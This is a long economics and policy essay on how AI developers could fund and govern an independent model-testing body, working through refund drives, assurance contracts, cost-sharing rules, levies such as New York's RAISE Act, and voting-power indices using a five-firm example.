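Refunds change how a fundraising drive can fail. If the organisers keep the money from a failed drive, a firm that expects failure pays nothing. If they return it, pledging is safe, but the drive can stall partway. Say A has pledged $49m and B $19m, which leaves the total $32m short. To close the gap alone, A would have to pledge $81m in total, B $51m or C $32m, which is slightly more than the body is worth to each firm. A and B could easily close the gap together, but neither gains by raising its pledge first.

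### What refunds can achieve

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved a theorem about funding drives with refunds. In their example, neighbours each offer any sum towards a streetlight, which is built if the offers cover its cost. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. If the neighbours together value the light at more than its cost, then in every equilibrium of the kind they consider, the light is built, the payments exactly cover the cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. These outcomes make up what economists call the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by acting alone. The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur, so in the five-firm example A could pay $5m or $80m.

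The result depends on a strict notion of equilibrium. Bagnoli and Lipman first discard any offer that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as an offer above what the project is worth to the person making it. They then require each person's offer to remain sensible if there is a tiny chance that the others make mistakes. Suppose a light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Neither will offer 0.6 or more, so an offer of 0.4 or less can never complete the sum. An offer between 0.4 and 0.6 might complete it and would leave a gain. Both neighbours therefore offer more than 0.4, which rules out the equilibrium in which both offer nothing.

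With more people, the proof relies on the chance that some make mistakes in their offers. If the planned offers fall short, the light is funded only if some people accidentally offer more than planned. The person with the most room to pay can raise their own offer so that success requires one fewer mistake. Because mistakes are rare, this makes success far more likely, so the higher offer is worthwhile.

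This is a lot to ask of a company's finance committee. In the drive that stalled at $68m, A would have to raise its pledge because B might pledge too much by mistake. The theorem shows that refunds remove any good reason for a drive to fail, but it doesn't show that real drives will succeed.

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. A small amount of uncertainty does little harm to the successful equilibria. With more uncertainty, each person weighs a lower payment against a lower chance of success, and the total may fall short even when the light is worth building.

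A body with several levels of quality is harder to fund. Bagnoli and Lipman give the example of two neighbours who each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, when one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth having. But if the neighbours' payments add up to 2.3, at least one of them is paying more than 1, and that person can pay 1 less, lose only the second light and come out 0.3 ahead. Raising money in rounds, with a separate drive and refunds for each light, solves this problem, although the proof needs a stricter notion of equilibrium. The levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe for AI audits have the same structure, so founders would probably do better to fund the basic level first and hold a separate drive for the next.

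### The five firms at three thresholds

A firm is indispensable if the others would not, or could not, reach the threshold without it. In the example, this is the case when the body's combined worth to the other firms is less than *T*. The indispensable firm must then pay at least the difference in any successful equilibrium. The most it can pay is what the body is worth to it, or *T* if that is less.

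| Threshold | Total gain if the body exists | Indispensable firms | What A may pay | Can "nobody pays" be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | $115m | none | $0 to $60m | no |
| $100m | $75m | A | $5m to $80m | yes |
| $160m | $15m | A, B and C | $65m to $80m | yes |

If the body needs $60m, A would rather pay the full amount than go without, so the body will exist. The other four firms together value it at $95m, so they could also fund it without A. If the body needs $100m, that is $5m more than the other four would pay. A must then pay at least $5m for the body to exist, and the firms could also fail to fund it.

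At a cost of $160m, B must pay between $35m and $50m, and C between $15m and $30m. The firms have less to bargain over, because the whole gain is only $15m. But A, B and C could each demand all of it, for a total of $45m. The funding would also be fragile, because if C valued the body at $14m instead of $30m, the total value would be $159m and no voluntary split could cover the cost.

As testing costs rise, a body may move from one row of the table to the next. A firm that could once have paid for everything then needs partners, and each new indispensable partner can hold up the deal.

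### Why the largest firm might pay nearly everything, or very little

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when members of a group differ in size, the small tend to exploit the great. The largest member gains so much from the shared good that it will pay for most of it whatever the others do, and the small members know this. With the $60m threshold, A would gain $20m by paying the whole cost, so the other firms can wait for it to do so. A could refuse to pay and insist that B pay $40m and C $20m, but its refusal is hard to believe because it would be better off paying the whole cost than leaving the threshold unmet.

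At $100m, B can no longer count on A to pay for everything, so Olson's argument is much weaker. It is strongest where each extra dollar buys a little more, as with a research fund. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) studies that case with consumers who divide their wealth between private spending and a shared good. If they have the same tastes, only those richer than some cut-off contribute. A small transfer of wealth between contributors leaves the total unchanged, because the recipient's contribution rises by as much as the other's falls. A larger transfer can change who contributes, and so change the total.

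The model suggests that a shift in revenue between two developers that both pay for research might not change the research budget, whereas a small developer's growth past the cut-off would. However, the prediction of an unchanged total assumes that people know one another's incomes. Barbieri and Malueg found that when incomes are private, redistribution can raise or lower the total even if the same people contribute. Wealth also limits companies less than households, because companies can borrow and raise capital.

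If firms compare each dollar they pay with the benefit it brings them, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose only A and B might fund research, and a budget of *G* million dollars is worth 80 × ln *G* million dollars to A and 50 × ln *G* million to B. An extra dollar is then worth 80/*G* dollars to A, so A keeps paying until the budget reaches $80m. B would stop at $50m, so it pays nothing and uses the research that A funds.

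This changes if A can commit first. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) showed that, with benefits of this form, a first mover that values the good more will leave the other to pay unless the other's value is less than about 37 percent of its own. B's is 62.5 percent of A's, so A commits to paying nothing, B pays $50m, and the budget is $30m smaller than if both had chosen at the same time. If the only other possible payer were D, whose value is 12.5 percent of A's, A would pay for everything itself. The fund raises the most when the firm that values it least has to commit first.

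Under the $100m hard threshold, the order in which firms commit changes how much each pays but not the total. Suppose A announces $5m and can't add to it later. The other four must then pay everything the body is worth to them or lose it. If A declares last, C, D and E can offer nothing and B can offer $20m, knowing that A will just barely agree to pay the remaining $80m. These are limiting cases, and firms left with no gain might resent it and refuse to pay. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which late contributors sometimes punished a low first payment by giving less, and going first brought no advantage.

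James Andreoni's *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising* (1998) reaches a very different conclusion about going first. When a project needs a minimum sum, everyone may hold back because everyone expects it to fail. A large early gift, known as seed money, can end that expectation by leaving a sum that someone else is willing to cover. Once A irrevocably pays $51m of the $100m, B would pay the remaining $49m alone if necessary, because the body is worth $50m to B. A then gains at least $29m, which is much less than the $75m it would gain by paying $5m, but far safer. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* reports a field experiment that supports Andreoni's prediction for household donors to a university.

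A therefore does best to commit a small sum if it is sure that the body will go ahead, but a large opening payment is worth more if it thinks the drive may collapse. However, irrevocable seed money can leave A paying for the whole body. Once A has handed over $21m that it cannot get back, the remaining $79m is less than the $80m the body is worth to A. The other firms can then wait for A to pay that as well, which would leave A spending $100m on a body worth $80m to it. A pledge that becomes void if the drive fails avoids this problem, because A can still withdraw all its money.

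### Who joins when members split the cost

A body is more likely to publish a scale of fees than to let each firm choose how much to give. Suppose its members split the $100m in proportion to their size, and the body opens only if no member would have to pay more than the body is worth to that member. If all five firms join, they pay $50m, $30m, $12m, $6m and $2m, and all of them gain.

But E can do better by staying out. The other four firms' bills would rise slightly, A's to $51m, and they would still go ahead. E would keep its $2m and still benefit from the body. Any one of B, C or D could do the same. Even without B, A's bill would be $71.4m, still less than $80m. Only A can't leave without closing the body.

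Economists who study cartels and environmental treaties call a group stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Three groups meet this test in the example.

| Members | Their payments | Firms that free-ride | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $62.5m and $37.5m | C, D and E | $17.5m |
| A, C and D | $73.5m, $17.6m and $8.8m | B and E | $6.5m |
| A, C and E | $78.1m, $18.8m and $3.1m | B and D | $1.9m |

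The three-member groups are stable because A is already paying close to its limit. If D left the group it forms with A and C, A's bill would rise to $80.6m and A would withdraw. The body therefore depends on D, even though D makes up only 6 percent of the industry. Firms outside a stable group already get the benefits, so joining would only cost them money.

A prefers to pair with B, but B would rather let A, C and D pay, because it gains $12.5m as a member and $50m as a free-rider. C would rather B joined, since C gains about $12m by joining A and D but $30m if B joins instead. B and C may therefore each announce that they are staying out and wait for the other to join. If neither does, A would be left with D and E and a bill of $86.2m, and the body would not open. A long sign-up period makes waiting easier, because a firm can watch others join and see whether it is still needed.

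Declining to test non-members' models would make staying out less attractive. But if the body would go ahead without a firm, that firm has reason to join only when the benefits it would lose by staying out are worth more than its bill. When all five firms are members, the body must therefore be able to withhold at least 60 percent of its value from B or D, and 40 percent from C or E. A testing service might be able to withhold that much, but a research fund that publishes its results almost certainly couldn't.

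### Conditional pledges and refund bonuses

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if total pledges reach the threshold, and is otherwise void or refunded. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town building a dike against a flood. A resident who works on a dike that the others abandon ends up with −100. If the others finish the dike, the resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. An assurance contract removes the risk of losing 100, but a resident who expects the others to finish still gets more by staying at home.

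The town could cancel the dike unless everybody helps. Nobody could then free-ride, and everyone helping would be an equilibrium. But nobody helping would also be an equilibrium, and if signing takes even a little effort, pessimism is enough to bring it about. A resident who expects the others to stay away has no reason to walk to the town hall, and her absence gives the others a reason to stay away. For an AI developer, signing might mean weeks of legal work and publicly revealing how much it values the body, so a firm that expects the drive to fail may well not sign.

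Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a refund bonus, a small payment to everyone who accepted if too few others did. Suppose an organiser offers A to E the size-based bills of $50m, $30m, $12m, $6m and $2m, requires all five to accept, and promises $1m to each accepting firm if any firm refuses. If the other four accept, A gains $30m by accepting and nothing by refusing. If any of them refuses, A still gets $1m by accepting. So accepting is better for A whatever it expects the others to do, and the same is true for each of the other firms. If all five see this, they accept, and the organiser never pays the bonus.

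Someone must still guarantee the promised payments. A philanthropist could do so in this example, since the organiser would never owe more than $4m. The organiser must also know what the body is worth to each firm, which is the greater difficulty. If E really valued it at $1m, E would refuse a bill of $2m, the other four would collect their bonuses, and the body would not be funded, even though the five firms would have gained $71m from it. Requiring only four acceptances would prevent this, but then a firm could again refuse in the hope that the other four would accept.

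Tabarrok first assumed that everyone places the same known value on the good. When he assumed instead that each person's value is private, the bonus improved the chances of success but no longer guaranteed it. In one case, where values were spread evenly between zero and a maximum and the organiser sought the highest profit, a contract offered to a large group succeeded about half the time. An organiser who only wanted to cover costs could charge less and might succeed more often. A small bonus won't persuade a company that opposes the body altogether, and if the contract requires every firm to join, that company can block it.

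For a research fund with no sharp threshold, matching payments may work better. Varian found that if two contributors each name a rate at which they will subsidise the other's payments, they end up funding the efficient amount. In the example with A and B, this would raise the budget from $80m to $130m, with A paying $80m and B $50m. With more than two firms, the scheme needs extra rules because each firm would like another to provide the subsidies.

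### Minimum participation clauses

Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement takes effect only once certain named firms, or a set number of firms, have signed. If the clause requires all five firms to sign, E can no longer assume that the others will go ahead without it. E must either pay $2m for a body worth $5m to it or have no body, so it signs.

This works only if E believes the others would abandon the agreement without it. If E refuses, the other four can amend the agreement and cover the cost by each paying slightly more. A would then gain $29m instead of $30m, which is much better than nothing. D and E can both foresee this. At a threshold of $100m, A is the only firm whose contribution the others could not replace, so the firms could doubt a clause naming any other firm. At $160m, a clause naming A, B and C would be entirely believable but nearly redundant, because the body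 can't exist without those three.

The threat is more believable when the body has to raise its money every year. Suppose A refused to pay for a year to force a missing firm to join. If the missing firm were E, A would give up $29m to save about $1m a year afterwards, and would need about 28 years to recover the loss. If it were B, A would give up only $8.6m, because it gains so little without B, and would then save $21.4m a year, recovering the loss in about five months. Yearly funding therefore makes the threat credible against a large firm, but small firms will probably still be able to stay out.

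Founders can also make it harder for themselves to change their minds. They could place the pledges with an outside trustee who must return them on a fixed date and may not accept new ones for a year. But if the firms can change the trustee's rules by agreement, a firm that refuses to pledge might count on them doing so.

### Levies and public money

A levy is a contribution required by law or by a licence. It solves the problem of who joins, at least for firms the law can reach. The planned Standards Authority would be a private body, so it could not impose one.

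Francisco Silva, an economist at the Catholic University of Chile, notes that the usual argument for compulsion relies on the government knowing everyone's preferences. A government that knew them could impose the best set of contributions, but governments don't. A regulator might therefore make firms pay for a body that is worth less than it costs, whereas a voluntary drive for such a body would probably fail. But the value firms place on the body leaves out the public's benefit from avoiding an accident. If the body cost $200m and was worth $175m to the firms and $100m to everyone else, the firms wouldn't fund it voluntarily, however they split the cost, and a levy would be justified.

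A levy can also displace money that firms would have given anyway. In the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, if a research fund places a small tax on its existing donors, they may cut their gifts by the same amount. Barbieri and Malueg found that the cut can be smaller or larger than the tax when donors don't know each other's incomes.

Under a hard threshold, even a modest sum from general taxation could make a large difference. If the state gave $25m towards the $100m body, the remaining $75m would be less than the body is worth to A, so it would no longer be an equilibrium for every firm to pay nothing. With a grant of only $6m, the other four firms could fund the body without A, since they value it at $95m in total and would need to find $94m. But they would be paying almost everything it is worth to them, so A would still have a strong bargaining position.

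## Theory: rules for dividing the cost

At a threshold of $100m, A could pay anything from $5m to $80m. A cost-sharing rule is a formula that sets what each firm pays, so the firms don't have to bargain over it. Founders can check three things about a rule. The first is whether any firm would pay more than the body is worth to it, because that firm will leave a voluntary body. The second is how easily a firm could reduce its bill by rearranging its accounts, and the third is which competitors the rule favours.

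The table applies the main rules to the five firms, in millions of dollars. The bills total $100m under every rule, apart from rounding.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Firms charged more than the body is worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Worth of the body to the firm* | *80* | *50* | *30* | *10* | *5* | |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | D and E |
| Shares by size | 50 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 2 | none |
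| Shares by worth | 45.7 | 28.6 | 17.1 | 5.7 | 2.9 | none |
| Graduated tiers with a floor | 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 4 | none |
| Payment by use | 36 | 32 | 20 | 8 | 4 | none |
| Shapley value, by layers of capacity | 56.2 | 26.2 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 2 | none |
| Serial rule, each test dearer than the last | 64.2 | 28.2 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | none |
| Serial rule, half of the cost fixed | 35 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 11 | D and E |

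### Equal shares, size, tiers and use

Equal shares fail because D and E would stay out, leaving the other three to pay $33.3m each, which is more than C will pay. A and B would then owe $50m each. The body is worth exactly $50m to B, so B would gain nothing by paying and would leave at the first cost overrun.

Dividing the cost in proportion to size leaves every firm in this example better off, but only because the body's value to each firm roughly follows the firm's size. If the body were worth $5m to D instead of $10m, D would drop out rather than pay its $6m share. It is also hard for a firm to lower its share by reorganising, since if it split in two, the halves would together owe what the whole firm owed. Each firm pays the same fraction of its size, so the rule does little to alter competition.

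Charging each firm in proportion to what the body is worth to it sounds fairer still, since every firm would keep 43 cents of each dollar of benefit. But only C knows what the body is worth to C, and it could cut its bill from $17.1m to $9.4m by claiming $15m instead of $30m. Size is a cruder measure of benefit, but outsiders can check it.

Graduated tiers put firms into bands and set one fee for each band. In the table, firms with at least a fifth of the industry pay $40m, firms with between 5 and 20 percent pay $8m, and smaller firms pay a floor of $4m. Tiers need only a rough measure of size, so the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's ways of counting revenue would seldom matter unless a firm was near a boundary. A firm's fee would jump by $32m if it grew from just under a fifth of the industry to just over, which would give it a good reason to delay booking a large sale from December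 to January. Founders can remove the jump by charging the higher rate only on the part of a firm's size above the line, as governments do with income tax. Flat bands also favour the biggest firm in each band. A pays the same as B although A is two-thirds larger, and C pays the same as D although C is twice as large.

Under payment by use, firms pay a fee for each model tested. Suppose they submit 25 models a year: nine from A, eight from B, five from C, two from D and one from E. The fee is then $4m a model, and every firm gains. But most of the body's cost is fixed, so if A submits fewer models, the body saves little and has to raise the fee. If A submits four, the fee is $5m, and D and E only break even. If A submits three, the fee is $5.26m, and D and E leave. The body must then collect $6.25m for each of the remaining 16 models, which is too much for C. Without C, B would owe $72.7m for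 its eight models, so B leaves too and the body closes.

A fee per model also discourages testing, which the founders want to increase. They could avoid most of these problems by covering the fixed cost with a yearly subscription and charging for each test only the cost it adds.

### Paying for layers of capacity

A runway long enough for a large jet also serves a small propeller plane, which doesn't need the last kilometre. Economists call the question of who should pay for that kilometre the "airport problem". *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2024) defines it by two conditions: users can be ranked by how much they need, and a facility that serves one user also serves everyone with lower needs at no extra cost.

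Firms could likewise differ in how much of a testing body they need. E might need only a standard set of tests, which a $10m body could run, while A might need the full $100m body, with secure access to the inside of A's models. Suppose that A to E, each on its own, would need bodies costing $100m, $70m, $40m, $20m and $10m. The airport method cuts the budget into layers and divides each layer equally among the firms that need it.

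| Layer of the budget | Firms that need it | Payment by each |
|---|---|---|
| first $10m | A, B, C, D and E | $2m |
| $10m to $20m | A, B, C and D | $2.5m |
| $20m to $40m | A, B and C | $6.7m |
| $40m to $70m | A and B | $15m |
| $70m to $100m | A | $30m |

E pays for one layer and owes $2m. D pays for two and owes $4.5m. C owes about $11.2m, B $26.2m and A $56.2m.

These bills are also the firms' Shapley values. If the firms join one at a time in random order, and each pays for the extra capacity it makes necessary, a firm's Shapley value is its average payment over all 120 possible orders. E adds to the cost only if it arrives first, which happens in one order out of five, so its average payment is a fifth of $10m. Littlechild and Owen proved in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that this average can be calculated without going through the orders, and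 found that it matched a rule others had already proposed for airport landing charges.

The method gives no group a reason to break away. B, C, D and E together pay $43.8m, while a body of their own would cost them $70m. But if a $70m body were worth the same $95m to them, they could fund one themselves. They would then no longer need A, as they do when no body costing less than $100m is useful.

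This result depends on the assumption that smaller bodies would be useful. If a body with less than $100m is useless, there is only one layer and every firm needs all of it. Each firm's Shapley value is then $20m, the equal split that drives out D and E. So founders who want to use this method have to know how much of the budget pays for things that even the smallest member needs, such as a secure building.

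Firms could also understate their needs. If C claimed to need only a $20m body, its bill would fall from $11.2m to $4.5m, and A and B would each pay $3.3m more. The body could discourage this by refusing to test C's models beyond the level C had paid for.

Definitions of a fair division differ. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, survey methods based on the Shapley value and the nucleolus. The nucleolus sets the bills so that the firm or group that saves least by cooperating saves as much as possible. With the same five needs, A would pay $51.9m, B $21.9m, C $13.8m, D $7.5m and E $5m. E's $5m is two and a half times its Shapley value and equals the body's full worth to it. The founders cannot use mathematics to decide which definition to choose. As the survey *Airport Problems* (2014) explains, research in this field aims to find out which fairness properties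 a rule can have at the same time.

### The serial rule

Testing one model uses up hours that evaluators could have spent on another, whereas landing a plane leaves the runway available for the next. *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) covers costs of this kind, where each firm requests an amount of output and the total cost depends on the sum of the requests. Moulin and Shenker assume decreasing returns, so each extra unit costs more than the last. This may hold for a body that has already hired the available experts and must outbid the laboratories for more.

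Suppose that A to E ask for 50, 30, 12, 6 and 2 units of testing, 100 in all, and that the cost in millions of dollars is the square of the total divided by 100. The calculation starts with the smallest request.

- E asks for 2 units. If all five firms had asked for 2, the total would be 10 units and the cost $1m. E pays a fifth of that, $0.2m.
- D asks for 6. With 2 units for E and 6 for each of the other four, the total would be 26 units and the cost $6.76m. D pays E's $0.2m plus a quarter of the extra $5.76m, which comes to $1.64m.
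- C asks for 12. The total would be 44 units and the cost $19.36m. C pays D's $1.64m plus a third of the extra $12.6m, or $5.84m.
- B asks for 30. The total would be 80 units and the cost $64m. B pays C's $5.84m plus half of the extra $44.64m, or $28.16m.
- A pays B's $28.16m plus the last $36m, or $64.16m.

A firm's bill therefore never depends on how much the larger firms ask for. If A doubled its request to 100 units, the total cost would rise to $225m and A would pay the whole increase. Sudhoelter (1998) contrasts the serial rule with the usual alternative, average-cost pricing, where every unit has the same price. Under average-cost pricing, A's extra demand would raise the price from $1m to $1.5m a unit, and the other four firms would together pay $25m more for the same amount of testing.

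This protection disappears when the fixed cost is large. Suppose the body costs $50m to open and $0.5m for each unit of testing. If all five firms asked for as little as E does, the cost would still be $55m, so E would owe $11m. D would owe $13m, and both would leave. A testing body with a secure building and a permanent staff is probably closer to this case, at least until it is so busy that it has trouble hiring.

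The serial rule and the airport method both divide each increase in cost equally among the firms whose requests reach that far. In the airport problem, the total cost depends on the single largest need, while in Moulin and Shenker's problem it depends on the sum of all the requests.

*Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public-Goods* (Moulin 1994) describes a simpler rule for a good that nobody can be kept from using. Each member reports how much of the good it wants, the group produces the lowest amount reported, and all members split the cost equally. If costs rise steeply enough with output, no member or group of members can gain by lying. Under this rule, however, E would set the level for everyone, and the industry would get a $10m body. If the body can withhold its more demanding tests from firms that have not paid for them, A and B can buy more without E's agreement. Splitting the cost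 of each level equally among the firms that buy it then gives the same bills as the airport method.

### What to measure

Any rule except equal shares needs a figure for each firm, such as its revenue or spending, and in practice the choice of figure may matter more than the choice of formula. Revenue tracks ability to pay, which is one reason older bodies such as the United Nations use measures of income. But a laboratory can spend billions on a dangerous model before it sells anything. A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would address this by regulating any developer that had spent more than $1bn on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

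The original law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year must cover the costs of administering the act "in pro rata shares". The legislators did not specify what the shares should be proportional to in the clause that creates this levy. If the state's Department of Financial Services charged by revenue instead of charging every registered developer the same amount, Alphabet would pay about seven and a half times as much as Anthropic, going by their third-quarter figures.

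The levy pays for an oversight office. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also launched a separate centre to evaluate advanced AI systems, with $55m in donations and capital. So even where the law makes developers pay for oversight, some of the money for testing comes from elsewhere.

Training compute is a better indicator of danger than revenue, because more compute generally produces a more capable model. But a developer can reduce its training compute without making its model safer, either by training a small model on the answers of a large one or by letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers, which doesn't count as training. New York partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning and other later modifications along with the original training run. A charge on compute also favours developers with efficient methods.

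Charging by the number of frontier models requires a definition of a new model. Developers update their products constantly, and a firm could avoid a charge by calling a major release an update. The RAISE Act has the same difficulty with its publication duties, which apply to new and "substantially modified" models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a large developer must publish its own process for deciding when a model counts as substantially modified. That may work for a disclosure duty, but if fees depended on it, each firm would help determine how much it owed. Charging per model also favours a firm that builds one very large model over a firm that releases several small ones.

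Assessed risk is the most attractive base in theory. A firm whose models could help someone build a weapon would pay more, and it could cut its bill by improving its safeguards. However, the body would earn more by finding danger, and firms would have a financial reason to dispute bad results or keep evaluators away from their most worrying models. A voluntary body also cannot charge D more than $10m, because a higher bill would drive D away even if its model most needed testing. This base therefore suits a compulsory levy better, with someone other than the evaluators setting the bills.

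### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers each pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that none would depend on the firm it was assessing. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the first money, and philanthropists could add to it.

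In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each top company, with capital spending of $19bn to $100bn, would pay about $10m to $50m. That spending has since grown a great deal, so the table applies their rate to the 2026 forecasts that *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected at the end of October.

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Payment at 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | $110m |
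| Alphabet | $195bn to $205bn | $98m to $103m |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $85m |
| Meta | $135bn to $145bn | $68m to $73m |
| Total | $720bn to $740bn | $360m to $370m |

These payments are upper limits, since the forecasts include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the four companies could supply the $100m of the example at a rate of about 0.014 percent. Koivula and Tlaie like a fixed percentage because the fund would grow with the industry, but it would also shrink with it. If capital spending fell by three-quarters, their rate would bring in about $91m, and a body that needs at least $100m would have to close while the models it was meant to test were still in use. Founders can avoid this by setting the budget first and working out the rate each year.

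The bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they rent much of their computing. If Anthropic uses a data centre that Amazon built, Amazon pays the charge. Suppose that in the five-firm example B rents all its computing from A, and that capital spending otherwise follows size. A's spending would then cover both firms' needs, so A would pay $80m and B nothing. The body is worth $80m to A, so A would have no net gain and could leave after any increase in the budget. A might recover some of the charge by raising B's rent, but only once their contract allowed it.

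A similar question is whether companies that mainly rent out computing should contribute. AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) places Oracle and the data-centre company Nebius in the same spending race as the four giants. If they joined the fund, they would pay for testing other companies' models, but if they stayed out, nobody would pay a charge on the computing they provide.

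The obvious fix is to count rented computing as well. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 0.05 percent would come to about $9m a year. To avoid charging for the same machines twice, the fund would then have to let owners deduct whatever they rent out. Each company would have to show the fund's accountants its rental contracts, which would be useful to competitors.

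Someone must also decide which spending is for general-purpose AI. This can be hard because a company may use the same chips to run a search engine and to train a model. Open Future (2026) complains that published figures for AI investment often mix money already spent with promised future spending. The OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* offers a common method, but it is meant for comparing countries, and a fund would need figures for single companies. The Office of Senator Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is a bill to transfer half of the equity in AI companies to the public. It would require a conglomerate to first separate its AI business from the rest and would tax only the separated part, but a voluntary fund could not ask for such a drastic step.

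### Flat fees and smaller rivals

A large firm may prefer a flat fee because it would pay less. It may also prefer one because the fee would take a larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue. Suppose that the five firms together earn $10bn a year in revenue, divided in proportion to their size, and that nobody may sell a frontier model without the body's certificate. A fee of $20m each would take 0.4 percent of A's revenue and 10 percent of E's.

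If D and E left the market, the other three would pay $33.3m each, and A would still pay less than the $50m it owes when shares are set by size. A would also gain customers. If it won half of D and E's $800m in annual sales and kept a tenth of that as profit, it would earn an extra $40m a year, more than its $33.3m fee.

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy of raising rivals' costs. A flat yearly fee does harm mainly by driving small firms out of business and deterring new ones. The remaining firms have little direct reason to raise prices, since the fee is the same however much they sell.

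The strategy works only if small firms cannot do without the certificate. In a voluntary body, D and E would decline to join, and A would lose their contributions while they went on selling. Laws, insurers or large customers would have to require the certificate. Demis Hassabis's plan would make it compulsory in its second stage. Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel is therefore stronger against that stage than against a voluntary club.

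A founder can also have innocent reasons to want a flat fee. It is simple, it requires no confidential figures, and testing a model from A may cost no more than testing one from E. A founder that supported a flat fee but offered small firms a discount or exemption would be hard to accuse of trying to shut them out.

Exempting small firms also has drawbacks, however. If the body exempted every firm with less than a tenth of the industry, D and E would be allowed to free-ride. Under shares by size, A would then pay $54.3m, B $32.6m and C $13m. The increase is a modest price for keeping two competitors in business. But C could split into two firms of 6 percent each and avoid paying its $13m. If B also split into four, A would face the full $100m and refuse to pay.

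New York guards against this by adding the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies under common control, before it applies the $500m line. Such a clause would cover C's two halves, but probably not looser ties, such as a large company's minority stake in a small developer whose models it sells. New York's line also creates a jump, as flat tiers do, because a developer just below it owes nothing. The state could soften the jump by exempting the first $500m of every firm's revenue, so that a firm with $501m would pay on only $1m.

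A small firm's model can still be harmful. In New York, a frontier developer below the threshold pays no share of the office's costs, but it must still publish a report on each new model and tell the office about serious incidents within 72 hours. A testing body could likewise examine E's models and charge the other four firms for the work. In the example, this would cost them a total of $2m a year.

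## Theory: how paying the most turns into influence, and what limits it

Under shares by size, A pays $50m of the $100m budget and E pays $2m. A will probably expect more say than E over what the body tests and publishes, and may get it even if the two firms have equal votes. This is especially a problem for a testing body, because it examines A's models.

### Four routes from money to influence

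Votes are the most visible route to influence. If members' votes are proportional to what they pay, the largest payer can openly pass or block decisions.

A large payer can also threaten to leave, and it may not need to state the threat. If staff know the body would close without A's money, they may soften a report on A's model before anyone asks them to.

A giver can also earmark its gift, so that the body may spend it only on a purpose the giver has chosen. For example, A might fund tests of whether models help with biological weapons, but not tests of whether they deceive their users.

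Finally, the body may depend on a firm for things other than money, such as access to its models, free computing or staff on loan. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) assumes that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1m a year. (FINRA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the model for the planned Standards Authority.) Twenty engineers on loan from A would be worth about $20m a year, a fifth of the body's budget. They would not count towards A's dues or votes, but A could recall them the week before a difficult test.

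A voting rule governs votes, and it can govern earmarked gifts if members must vote on accepting them. It can't keep a firm from leaving or make it open its models. A firm that loses votes may rely more on its other means of influence.

### How votes differ from voting power

A voting power index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. Shapley and Shubik (1954) introduced the best-known index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They warned that a voting system can hide a bias in power that its designers never intended. As with the Shapley value for costs, the members join one at a time in random order, here to support a motion. The member whose votes bring the total up to the required number is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

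A formula gives the same figure. In a group of *n* members, member *i*'s index is the sum of *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! over every coalition that loses without *i* and wins with *i*, where *s* is the coalition's size before *i* joins.

Suppose votes are proportional to payments and a motion needs more than half the votes. A has exactly 50 percent, so it can win with any one partner. The other four firms together also have 50 percent, so they can't win without A. A is therefore pivotal unless it comes first, which happens in one order out of five. Its index is 80 percent, the highest possible for one of five members that can't decide alone. When A does come first, whichever firm comes second is pivotal, so B, C, D and E have 5 percent each, even though B pays 15 times as much as E.

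The table gives the index, in percent, under this rule and several others. A ceiling limits both A's payment and its votes, and the other firms make up the difference in proportion to their size.

| Voting rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by size, more than half needed | 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Votes by size, at least 70 percent needed | 55 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Votes by size, at least 75 percent needed | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
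| Ceiling of 41 percent, more than half needed | 40 | 23 | 23 | 7 | 7 |
| Ceiling of 40 percent, more than half needed | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes by size, more than half and at least three firms needed | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ceiling of 40 percent, more than half and at least three firms needed | 27 | 27 | 27 | 10 | 10 |
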